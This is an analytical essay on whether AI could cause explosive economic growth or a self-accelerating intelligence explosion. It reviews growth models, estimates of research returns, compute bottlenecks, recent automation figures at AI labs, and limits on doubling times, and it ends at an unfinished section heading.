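In their model of the future, automation helps people find new ideas, and new ideas make further automation possible. If machines across the economy keep improving at their historical rate, growth rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. Average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones's slides from May 2026 put growth in this fast case at 13% by 2040.

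The fast case starts from growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the actual rate, so it doesn't describe the present economy. It would probably be a gradual takeoff by Christiano's definition. Jones and Tonetti approximate it with a hyperbola with an exponent of 2.06, so each doubling takes about 48% as long as the last. The approximation reaches infinity in 23 years, but the full simulation takes about 40 because machines must first take over the last human tasks.

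In the slow case, the feedback loop has a strength of 0.95, and growth explodes only above 1. Growth still eventually settles at 19% a year, far above normal, if people's share of tasks keeps shrinking towards zero. The transition is so slow that the scenarios with and without full automation look the same for about 75 years. If 3% of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls back towards the rate at which people improve, which is 0.5% a year in the model.

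### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that faster growth was already on its way. He used "singularity" to mean a point after which improvements in computing make economic growth accelerate sharply. The key question for him was how easily information technology can substitute for other inputs.

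Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation in which the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25 and technology improves capital by 10% a year. Capital slowly takes a larger share of income and growth accelerates, even though the rate of innovation stays constant. This is the opposite of the weak-link case, because abundant machines can make up for scarce workers.

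Nordhaus derived six predictions from the model, and American data contradicted four of them. Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* reports, among other results, that productivity growth wasn't accelerating, the price of investment goods wasn't falling faster relative to wages, and the stock of capital wasn't rising rapidly relative to output. Capital's share of national income was rising, but only modestly. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

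These tests are useful but designed to detect one kind of acceleration. In Jones and Tonetti's central scenario, growth speeds up for decades while capital's share of income stays at roughly 36%, so a test based on that share would miss the acceleration. The tests' data also predate modern language models. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows Nordhaus's indicators over time, and cautions that readings consistent with a takeoff would not prove explosive growth was coming.

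### What follows if AI can do every task

If machines can do people's work, investment can enlarge the workforce, and most growth models then predict explosive growth. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) work out the conditions this requires.

In one of their models, output is *Y* = *AK*^β, where *K* is the stock of machines, including AI workers, and *A* is productivity. Investment can raise both. They use an estimate that doubling research effort raises American productivity by about 25%, or 0.32 of a doubling. Growth then accelerates if β is above 0.68, that is, if doubling the stock of machines raises output by more than 60%. Economists often assume a β of 1, since a second copy of every factory and worker should produce as much as the first.

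This leaves considerable room for shortages of land or energy, but β might not stay constant. If land or energy is a weak link, its share of costs will rise as everything else becomes abundant, and growth will eventually slow. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that people who cite such limits rarely calculate how soon they would matter. This is a fair objection to an argument that growth can't reach 30% a year, but it doesn't show that the limits are far away.

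Another of their models produces explosive growth without any new ideas. Suppose that AI and the computers it runs on cost $15,000 for each human worker they replace, a figure based on estimates of how much computation the brain performs. If the economy saves 20% of its output and invests it in AI workers and other capital, output grows by about 30% a year. At $50,000 per worker, the economy would have to save about 46% of its output to grow as fast.

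Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They consider regulation one of the more serious obstacles, but think it would work only with lasting international coordination, because any large country would have much to gain by allowing automation.

In his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson shares Roodman's doubts about models in which growth stays constant, and considers both explosive growth and stagnation plausible this century. However, the experts in the most comprehensive survey he found all gave a 90% chance that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average up to 2100. But they weren't asked about explosive growth or told how advanced AI might cause it.

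### How long people remain necessary

The two sides agree on more of the economics than their forecasts suggest. Aghion and his co-authors found that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas, as did Jones and Tonetti. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about which tasks people will still have to do, and for how long.

In Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model, as long as capital's share of income is steady, income per person grows at roughly the rate at which workers improve, plus 1.43 times the rate at which people's share of tasks shrinks. That share has recently shrunk by about 1.7% a year, so it halves about every 41 years. For income to grow by 30% a year, people's share of tasks would have to shrink about ten times as fast, halving every four years or so. Explosive growth is therefore possible in the model, but only if automation moves far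 faster than it has since 1950.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because its author, a private investor, thinks general-purpose robots will match a typical human worker by about 2030. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people may keep doing for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor argues that machines will soon do whichever of these tasks growth depends on, and that σ will then no longer matter much because the remaining weak links won't be human.

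The 2030 date seems optimistic because it relies on rapid progress in cognitive tasks carrying over to physical ones, which need hardware as well as software. Moravec's Paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with physical skills that people find easy, is a reason to doubt that this progress will carry over. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) distinguishes physical tasks that take a great deal of computing power to automate from those that no amount of computing power could automate. If computing power is limited, tasks of the first kind are enough to keep people necessary. If it grows without limit, people remain necessary only if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate.

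The blog makes a stronger point when it asks what "essential" means. A good kindergarten may be essential to people's welfare but not to building another robot factory. Machines could then multiply very quickly while human services held back growth in measured output, since services would make up an increasing share of spending. A model in which every task is equally indispensable can't show the number of machines growing much faster than measured output.

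According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), recent work by Davidson and colleagues finds that growth could approach infinity even in an economy with bottlenecks, if automation advances fast enough. Investors seem to expect something between that and near-normal growth. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) use data on AI investment to infer expected long-run growth of about 7% a year, with a great deal of uncertainty. At that rate, output would double about every ten years.

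### Adoption and output so far

Narayanan and Kapoor give a different reason to expect slow change. They think the pace depends mainly on how quickly people and organisations adopt AI, rather than on how quickly AI improves. Companies have to reorganise work, train staff and satisfy regulators before they gain much from a new technology. Jones points out that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, and that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles. Unlike a permanent weak link, slow adoption only delays growth, but a delay of several decades would make most forecasts of explosive growth wrong.

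There is good evidence that AI speeds up individual tasks. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) reports studies in which it cut the time needed for writing, programming, legal work and other tasks by 15% to more than 50%. But American workers used generative AI in only 4.1% of their work hours in late 2024 and 5.7% in mid-2025, according to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*.

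If AI cut the time for all the work in those hours by 15% to 50%, it would save about 1% to 6% of total working time. A 6% saving would be obvious in national statistics, but a saving of only 1% would be difficult to detect. Syverson (2026) thinks we still can't tell from the data whether AI is affecting productivity across the economy, let alone by how much. He also notes that earlier general-purpose technologies did make productivity grow faster. This is compatible with Jones's steady 2%, since a temporary acceleration can raise output without changing the long-run growth rate.

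Businesses report little effect from AI so far. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues. Nine out of ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise output by 0.8% and productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, which would add less than half a percentage point a year to productivity growth.

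The survey is strong evidence that AI has not yet transformed most firms. It is much weaker evidence about the next decade, because executives know their own businesses better than they know what AI will soon be able to do. The forecasts of explosive growth are also about AI that can replace workers across the economy, which these firms don't yet have. Both sides should expect low growth now, so they will learn more from how fast growth changes than from its current level.

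### Narrow and broad capabilities

Economic output can grow slowly even while AI's ability to improve AI grows quickly. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones have to improve for AI research to speed itself up.

They think this kind of split could arise because some tasks are much easier to check than others. An AI can try thousands of changes to a program and measure which one runs fastest, but testing thousands of ways to run a company or care for a patient is much harder. More computing power might therefore make AI better than humans at optimising algorithms, while a shortage of good data held it back elsewhere.

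Broad ability may not grow faster even if algorithmic progress speeds up. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples in one year and rises ninefold in the next, but each tripling in the second year adds half as much to broad ability as the tripling in the first. Algorithms improve much faster in the second year, but broad ability grows by the same percentage in both.

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the clean division between easily checked tasks and other work is a simplification. Faster progress on easily checked tasks would probably include much of programming and mathematics, which would have some effect on the economy, and it could eventually spread to other work. Under the weak-link formula, the effect on total output could still be small for some time, because even infinitely productive software would add only a few percent.

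A narrow acceleration wouldn't need a booming economy to pay for it either. An AI company whose revenue is growing quickly can buy more chips and data while national output grows at its usual rate. This makes Yudkowsky's view that the economy could stay normal until superintelligence arrives easier to reconcile with mainstream economics, but it doesn't make his timescale of hours or days any more likely.

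Jones thinks AI could become dangerous quickly even if growth stays slow. An attacker needs to break only one weak link, while the benefits of AI may not arrive until machines have strengthened nearly all of them. An AI that was superhuman at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system long before it had much effect on the growth rate.

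## Whether automated AI research would speed itself up

AI research could speed itself up even while the wider economy grows slowly, but only if better AI adds research capacity faster than new discoveries get harder to find. Optimists and sceptics mostly use the same growth model to compare these two rates.

### A model of research that feeds on itself

Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to describe innovation in general. Applied to AI, and with units chosen to avoid an extra constant, it is

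$$\dot A = L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when AI reaches the same ability with half the computation. *Ȧ* is the rate at which researchers add to it, and *L* is the amount of research labour.

The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.6, they make progress only 52% faster, because they duplicate work or wait for one another's results. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 29%.

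Human research has kept going at a steady pace because the number of researchers has grown. In the model, efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as research labour. This ratio is *r*, the returns to research effort. If *r* is 1.4, efficiency doubles 1.4 times whenever cumulative research effort doubles. (Ord's paper on intelligence explosions uses the letter *r* for a different quantity.)

Now suppose AI does all the research. A company with a fixed amount of compute *C* can run twice as many AI researchers when its algorithms become twice as efficient, so *L* = *CA*. Substituting this into the model gives

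$$\dot A = C^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta}, \quad\text{so}\quad \frac{\dot A}{A} = C^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

The growth rate rises with *A* if λ is greater than β, that is, if *r* is above 1. Growth is then hyperbolic, and each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, progress continues but slows.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the threshold with an AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, efficiency has doubled and the same computers can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two AIs need three months and then four AIs need four and a half, so progress slows. But if each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and efficiency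 in the formula becomes infinite after eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but in the second case the number of AIs grows faster than the number of papers each doubling takes.

### The same r can give different speeds

Although *r* determines whether progress accelerates, it doesn't determine how quickly. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithmic efficiency roughly triples every year, according to Cunningham and colleagues. That is a doubling every 7.6 months. If the first doubling after full automation takes a time *T*, the growth rate becomes ten times as high after

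$$T \times \frac{0.9}{1-2^{-(\lambda-\beta)}}$$

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Gain in efficiency before the pace is tenfold | Time needed if T is 7.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 71% | 100-fold | 23 months |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 81% | about 2,200-fold | 36 months |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 87% | 100,000-fold | 53 months |

The first two rows have the same *r*, but the second takes a year longer because its researchers work less well in parallel. In the last row, efficiency must improve 100,000-fold before progress is ten times faster. Algorithms might approach a physical or mathematical limit before then, in which case progress would never get that fast, even though *r* started well above 1.

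### Estimating r from human research

Nobody has observed fully automated AI research, so researchers estimate *r* from research done by humans. They compare how fast algorithms have improved in a field with how fast the number of people working on them has grown. Eth and Davidson collected such estimates from Epoch AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) relies on newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI.

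| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | – |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Computer vision (earlier Epoch AI analysis) | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 | – |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | – |

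Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the estimate for language models, which is probably the most relevant, has a range entirely above 1.

The ranges also leave out some of the uncertainty. Ho and Whitfill measure research labour by the number of people who published papers in a field, which is misleading if ideas come from neighbouring fields whose workforces grew at a different rate. Compute also grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the apparent gains from better algorithms may have depended on larger computers. Chan and colleagues expect this to make the estimates too high for a world with fixed compute. But most estimates could be too low because they cover only the first stage of training and ignore later improvements, such as fine-tuning and better use of tools.

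The existing estimates also measure the compute needed to train AI, while the model depends on the compute needed to run it. Doubling the number of AI researchers on a fixed set of computers requires AI that takes half as much compute to run. More efficient training lets a company build a better AI, but no one knows how many extra researchers that is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the two are proportional and call this assumption potentially questionable.

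### From r to a timescale

Chan and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI and Anthropic, estimate that AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. In their supplement, they average Ho and Whitfill's results to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Each later doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before, and progress becomes ten times faster after 17 months.

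The calculation assumes that *r* stays constant while efficiency improves more than 300-fold, and that AI researchers never run short of data or experimental compute. The λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, while in most models it makes progress at most twice as fast. If λ is 1 and *r* stays the same, reaching the tenfold pace takes 23 months instead of 17. With a λ of 0.6, it takes 37 months. If the original exponents are right but the first doubling takes 7.6 months, reaching the tenfold pace takes 29 months.

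In one respect, though, the calculation is conservative. It starts from today's rate of progress, but full automation would probably bring a large increase in research labour at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 of them to do a researcher's daily work. That is the equivalent of 20 million researchers, but the true number could be about ten times higher or lower.

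Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, includes this initial jump. They imagine a company replacing each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which raises research labour 900-fold. They guess, partly from surveys of AI researchers, that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. Their median *r* is 1.2, and they give about a 60% chance that progress would keep accelerating after the jump. They also assume that *r* falls as software approaches its limits, which they place between a millionfold and a ten-quadrillionfold improvement away.

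| AI progress at the recent pace | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

These results depend heavily on the initial jump. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to better software and half to more compute, and they hold compute constant after automation. Three years of overall progress therefore requires six years of software progress, which would take nine months at a steady eight times the old rate. Ten years of overall progress in one year would require software to average 20 times its old rate, which would take either an unusually large initial jump or sustained acceleration over a long range. Davidson and Houlden say that their exact numbers shouldn't be trusted, which is fair because much of the model rests on guesswork.

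Even an *r* below 1 could allow a burst of fast progress. Eth and Davidson give an example in which automation reduces the doubling time to one month and *r* is 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but efficiency still improves about 30-fold in under a year.

The AI Futures Project relies less on *r*. For its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, it estimated how long people would take to develop superhuman AI without AI assistance, and how much AI would speed up the work at each stage. According to Forethought, the group expected AI that matches top programmers to speed up the work fivefold, and a superhuman researcher to speed it up 417-fold. Davidson and Houlden's model gives only about a 20% chance that events move faster than in the group's median scenario. The group's estimate of a 1.5-year takeoff is close to Chan and colleagues' 17 months, but the two figures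 measure different things.

### Compute for experiments

Automated researchers would still need compute to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research compute in 2024 for the final training of its models and the other 90% for experiments. If the number of automated researchers grows a thousandfold and the number of chips stays the same, each researcher gets a thousandth as much compute for experiments.

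Forethought's model allows for this by treating research effort as a mixture of labour and compute:

$$R = L^{\alpha}C^{1-\alpha}$$

The condition for acceleration becomes λα/β > 1. With Chan and colleagues' exponents and an α of 0.7, the left side is 0.97, so progress would slow down instead of accelerating. A fairly modest dependence on experiments is therefore enough to reverse their conclusion. (Forethought's median of 1.2 already includes a reduction of this kind.)

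The formula may still overstate the speed-up, because it assumes that a large enough workforce can make up for any shortage of compute. If labour can't replace compute that easily, extra AI researchers eventually add almost nothing. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu investigated this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

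The disagreement is largely about how big an experiment must be to be useful. Suppose researchers can learn something about the best models only from experiments that use at least 1% as much compute as the largest training run. A company with a fixed number of chips then can't run more experiments as its algorithms improve, because better algorithms improve the experiments and the largest run equally. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion in this case. If much smaller experiments are informative enough, researchers can run more of them as algorithms improve, and compute limits progress less.

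Researchers already predict the performance of large models from very small ones, which is some evidence that small experiments are useful. AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* also thought that having a tenth as much compute would slow them down by only 40%. If each further tenfold cut had the same effect, researchers with a thousandth of the compute would work at about a fifth of their original pace, and a thousand times as many of them would still achieve far more in total. But this extrapolates far beyond the researchers' guess, which was only about a single tenfold cut.

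### Gains that need larger computers

Some algorithmic improvements help only when a company trains very large models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without certain innovations and extrapolated the results to the largest training runs. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that changes that depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, which leaves a factor of only 2.6 from everything else.

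A 2.6-fold gain over 11 years is one doubling every eight years, compared with less than a year in most other estimates. If progress at fixed compute were that slow, AI research would have little chance of speeding itself up. But this reading is too pessimistic, because a company that automates its research will already own enormous computers and can benefit fully from any new method that works at their scale. It would miss out only on methods that need even larger computers.

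Cunningham and colleagues show how this could stop an acceleration in an extreme case. Let *T* be training compute and suppose that

$$\text{capability} = \min(A,T)\times T$$

Better algorithms raise capability until *A* equals *T*. After that, they add nothing until the company gets more compute, however quickly automated researchers discover them. However, past research may have favoured methods that suit larger computers because researchers expected computers to keep growing. Researchers who knew that compute would stay fixed might look for different methods and find them. Data from a period when compute was growing quickly can't show how well those researchers would do.

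### More automated tasks and cheaper AI labour

In the models so far, enough weak researchers can replace any brilliant one. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates AI progress into gains in *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and gains in *efficiency*, how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

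Sustained acceleration requires AI's efficiency and capability to both improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI does its existing tasks faster, but the remaining human tasks limit overall progress, much as weak links do in the wider economy. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same AI labour over more and more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates a separate return for each, and both have to be above 1. The estimated return for efficiency is 1.07, because AI has recently become about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff at the largest companies has grown about 2.4-fold.

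The return for capability is 3.45, and it relies on time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that AI completes with a 50% success rate. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that previously only people could do, and attributes a little under half of the growth in time horizons to better software.

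These central estimates put AI just over the threshold, but they are too uncertain for that to mean much. The 95% ranges are 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Both returns are above 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency is the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations, and knowing exactly how fast it improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs combined.

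The capability estimate could well be too high. It assumes that research at an AI company has roughly the same mix of short and long tasks as a set of 96 benchmark tasks, and that AI can do every task up to a certain length. Real research may include short tasks that AI finds very hard, such as deciding which of two ideas deserves a month of experiments. The model also leaves out the need for experimental compute. The estimate could also be too low, because the model leaves little room for AI with much better judgement than any human researcher, a possibility central to the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

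Uneven progress could also produce a brief burst of acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that needs two processes, only one of which AI can improve. The other process then limits the whole system, and progress stalls. Some algorithms also have little room left for improvement. Code that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

### Loops through hardware and other companies

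A software loop too weak to accelerate progress on its own could still do so in combination with other loops. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek set out the general theory in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026). Better AI can help design chips and earn money to buy more of them. Cunningham and colleagues build on this theory and show that the strengths of the loops add together. If the software loop has a strength of 0.8 and the loop through revenue and compute has a strength of 0.3, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates, though neither loop is strong enough alone.

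Companies can also strengthen one another's self-improvement loops. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models how improvements spread between laboratories through publications, shared software and staff who change jobs. Suppose each of two equal companies gets 0.6 units of further progress from each unit of its own improvements and 0.5 from each unit of its rival's. Each company alone is below the threshold of 1, but together they reach 1.1. This fits Hanson's view that AI projects depend heavily on progress elsewhere, but in Burtsev's model the shared progress makes an industry-wide explosion more likely.

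In Burtsev's model, fast progress isn't good evidence that AI research has begun to accelerate itself, because hiring more people or buying more chips can make AI improve faster without strengthening the feedback loop. A loop that has only just passed the threshold may also look like ordinary progress for some time, especially if each new generation of AI takes long to build.

### How strong the loop is today

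People still do much of AI research, so we can't tell from *r* alone whether today's AI has begun a self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask how much each improvement in AI adds to research. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines results from many benchmarks. They estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points, and that research effort must roughly double to produce the next doubling. Progress therefore sustains its own acceleration only if each additional point makes research at least 15% more productive.

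The available evidence suggests an effect smaller than 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, which works out to a compounded gain of 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and making engineers four times as productive doesn't make research as a whole four times as fast.

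This is decent evidence that AI research was not sustaining its own acceleration over the whole period, but weaker evidence that it isn't doing so now. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last ten points, the gain would be 15% per point, which is right at the threshold.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples every year, but they also cite an estimate that it grows tenfold a year when every stage of AI development is included. If research inputs still grew threefold a year, this faster efficiency growth would lower the threshold to about 7%. But research inputs may now be growing much faster, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

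The laboratories' other figures also show rapid automation.

| What the laboratory measured | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote | low single digits (January 2025) | over 80% (May 2026) |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision | 1% (March 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | 2024 level | about 8 times as much (second quarter of 2026) |
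| How often Claude beat human researchers at making research decisions | 50% (models released in 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |

None of these figures shows that AI progress as a whole has become even twice as fast. If programming takes up 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it four times faster, the researcher's work as a whole goes only 1.4 times as fast. Even instant programming would raise this only to 1.7. In a METR survey from early 2026, technical workers estimated that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Such estimates are unreliable, and an earlier METR trial found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down.

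Current systems also still need human help with some research. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 Astra fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. They conclude that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it. To check this, outsiders would need to know how AI companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running automated researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on how much companies spend running automated researchers.

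## How short a doubling time can get

If AI research starts to speed itself up, each doubling will take less time than the last until the doubling time reaches some limit. For years, a doubling time that will level off at a month could look the same as one that will eventually fall to a day.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple runaway process in 1985. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and AI running on those computers then takes over their work. The AI's first doubling takes two years, but the AI then works twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The doublings together take four years, at which point computing speed in this model becomes infinite.

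If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one takes a month. From then on, growth is exponential, at a constant 4,096-fold a year. At the end of year four, when Solomonoff's formula reaches infinity, computers are only 64 times as fast as at the start. By the end of year five there have been 18 doublings, a gain of about 260,000-fold.

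The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that computing speed doesn't have to double with each generation for the formula to reach infinity. If the *n*th generation of machines is *n*² times as fast as the first, and the first takes two years, all the generations together take about 3.3 years. If the *n*th generation is only *n* times as fast, the total has no limit. The first 83 generations take ten years, and about 12,000 take twenty. Progress is still exponential in this case, but it never becomes infinite.

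Both models leave out the growing amounts of labour and money that faster chips have required. They also assume that each generation can arrive almost immediately after the last, and Ord argues that this assumption matters most.

### Generation time and doubling time

Ord uses *generation time* for how long one full round of AI improving AI takes. The doubling time also depends on how much each round achieves:

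$$\text{doubling time} = \frac{\text{generation time}}{\log_2(\text{gain per round})}$$

A one-day round that doubles ability has the same doubling time as a two-day round that quadruples it. A population's doubling time can be much shorter than its generation time. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) gives figures for fruit flies, in which a pair under ideal conditions could become about 202 adults in one eight-day generation. That is 101-fold growth, so the population doubles every 1.2 days.

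The research models in the previous section treat improvement as continuous, so their doubling times can fall to zero regardless of how long a round takes. Ord shows that this is impossible if each round takes a fixed amount of time. With one-month rounds, only 60 fit into five years. Each produces a finite gain, however large, so ability is still finite at the end.

If ability *A* grows continuously according to *Ȧ* = *A*², starting from 1 and with time in months, it becomes infinite after one month. If each monthly round instead adds *A*² to *A*, ability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over five months. The doubling time is under three days by the fifth round and keeps falling towards zero, but ability never becomes infinite.

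Ord's theorem gives two conditions for ability to reach infinity at a finite date. The generation times must add up to a finite total, and the gains must add up to an infinite one. If the *n*th generation takes 1/*n* years, the total time is infinite, so ability can't reach infinity by any finite date, however large the gains are. If it takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, the total is about 100 years, and ability reaches infinity in that time even if the gains are only 1, then 1/2, then 1/3, and so on.

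Hardly anyone expects infinite ability, so the theorem is most useful for showing where acceleration would stop. Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short, and describes a plausible path with four phases. First, human researchers make exponential progress. Automation then shortens the rounds, so growth becomes superexponential. Once the rounds are as short as they can get, growth is exponential again, but much faster. Finally, ability approaches a ceiling and progress slows. The return to exponential growth assumes that each round improves ability by the same percentage. If that percentage kept rising, growth would remain superexponential even after the rounds stopped shortening.

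### What daily doublings would require

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) think it conceivable that *effective compute*, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms, could eventually double every day or so, about 100 times the recent pace. They offer this as a theoretical limit and say that the real maximum could be much lower.

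The gain needed from each round depends heavily on how long the round takes. The table counts a month as 30 days.

| Length of a round | Gain per round to double daily | To double weekly | To double monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 2-fold | 10% | 2% |
| One week | 128-fold | 2-fold | 18% |
| One month | about a billionfold | 20-fold | 2-fold |
| Three months | about 10²⁷-fold | 7,400-fold | 8-fold |

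A billionfold gain in one round is hard to believe. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could become about a trillion times as efficient before it approached physical limits, so a second billionfold gain would run into those limits. Daily doublings are therefore plausible only if a round takes a few days at most.

### How long real rounds take

Davidson and colleagues divide AI's self-improvement into three feedback loops. Their estimates are very rough, and their odds of acceleration apply only if regulation and other human obstacles don't interfere.

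| Loop | Current delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new system, much less for later refinements | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build new plants | 80% | 100,000-fold using energy available on Earth |

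The feedback loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest. Chip production is more likely to accelerate than algorithm research because doubling its inputs should roughly double its output, whereas better algorithms get harder to find. But it is also slower, because building a chip plant takes far longer than training an AI.

Better chip designs can reach production within weeks, but replacing the world's existing chips takes much longer. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has recently doubled about every 12 months. If the stock of AI chips has grown at the same rate, factories need about a year to make as many chips as already exist. A company could get enough new chips for its own training sooner by taking a larger share of production.

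Some rounds of the software loop are much shorter. Ord notes that an AI can redesign its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and organises its work, in seconds. Within a day, developers can also implement and test some forms of post-training, which refines a model after its main training run. According to Davidson and colleagues, selected improvements of this kind have increased effective compute 5- to 30-fold. That is two to five doublings, so a developer who found one such improvement could briefly achieve a doubling time of hours.

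These gains probably wouldn't last. Ord expects an AI that keeps rewriting its own scaffold to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Davidson and colleagues also expect diminishing returns from post-training, after which the time needed to train new models would limit progress. They consider a takeoff lasting minutes to days very unlikely for this reason and because compute is limited.

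Training time also casts doubt on the end of the 17-month acceleration that Chan and colleagues calculated, when the ninth doubling takes only about 15 days. If a round of training still takes three months, each round would by then have to improve efficiency 64-fold. Their formula reaches infinity less than two months later, before another training run could finish. Chan and colleagues accept that the formula breaks down at this point, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

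### Shorter training and larger jumps

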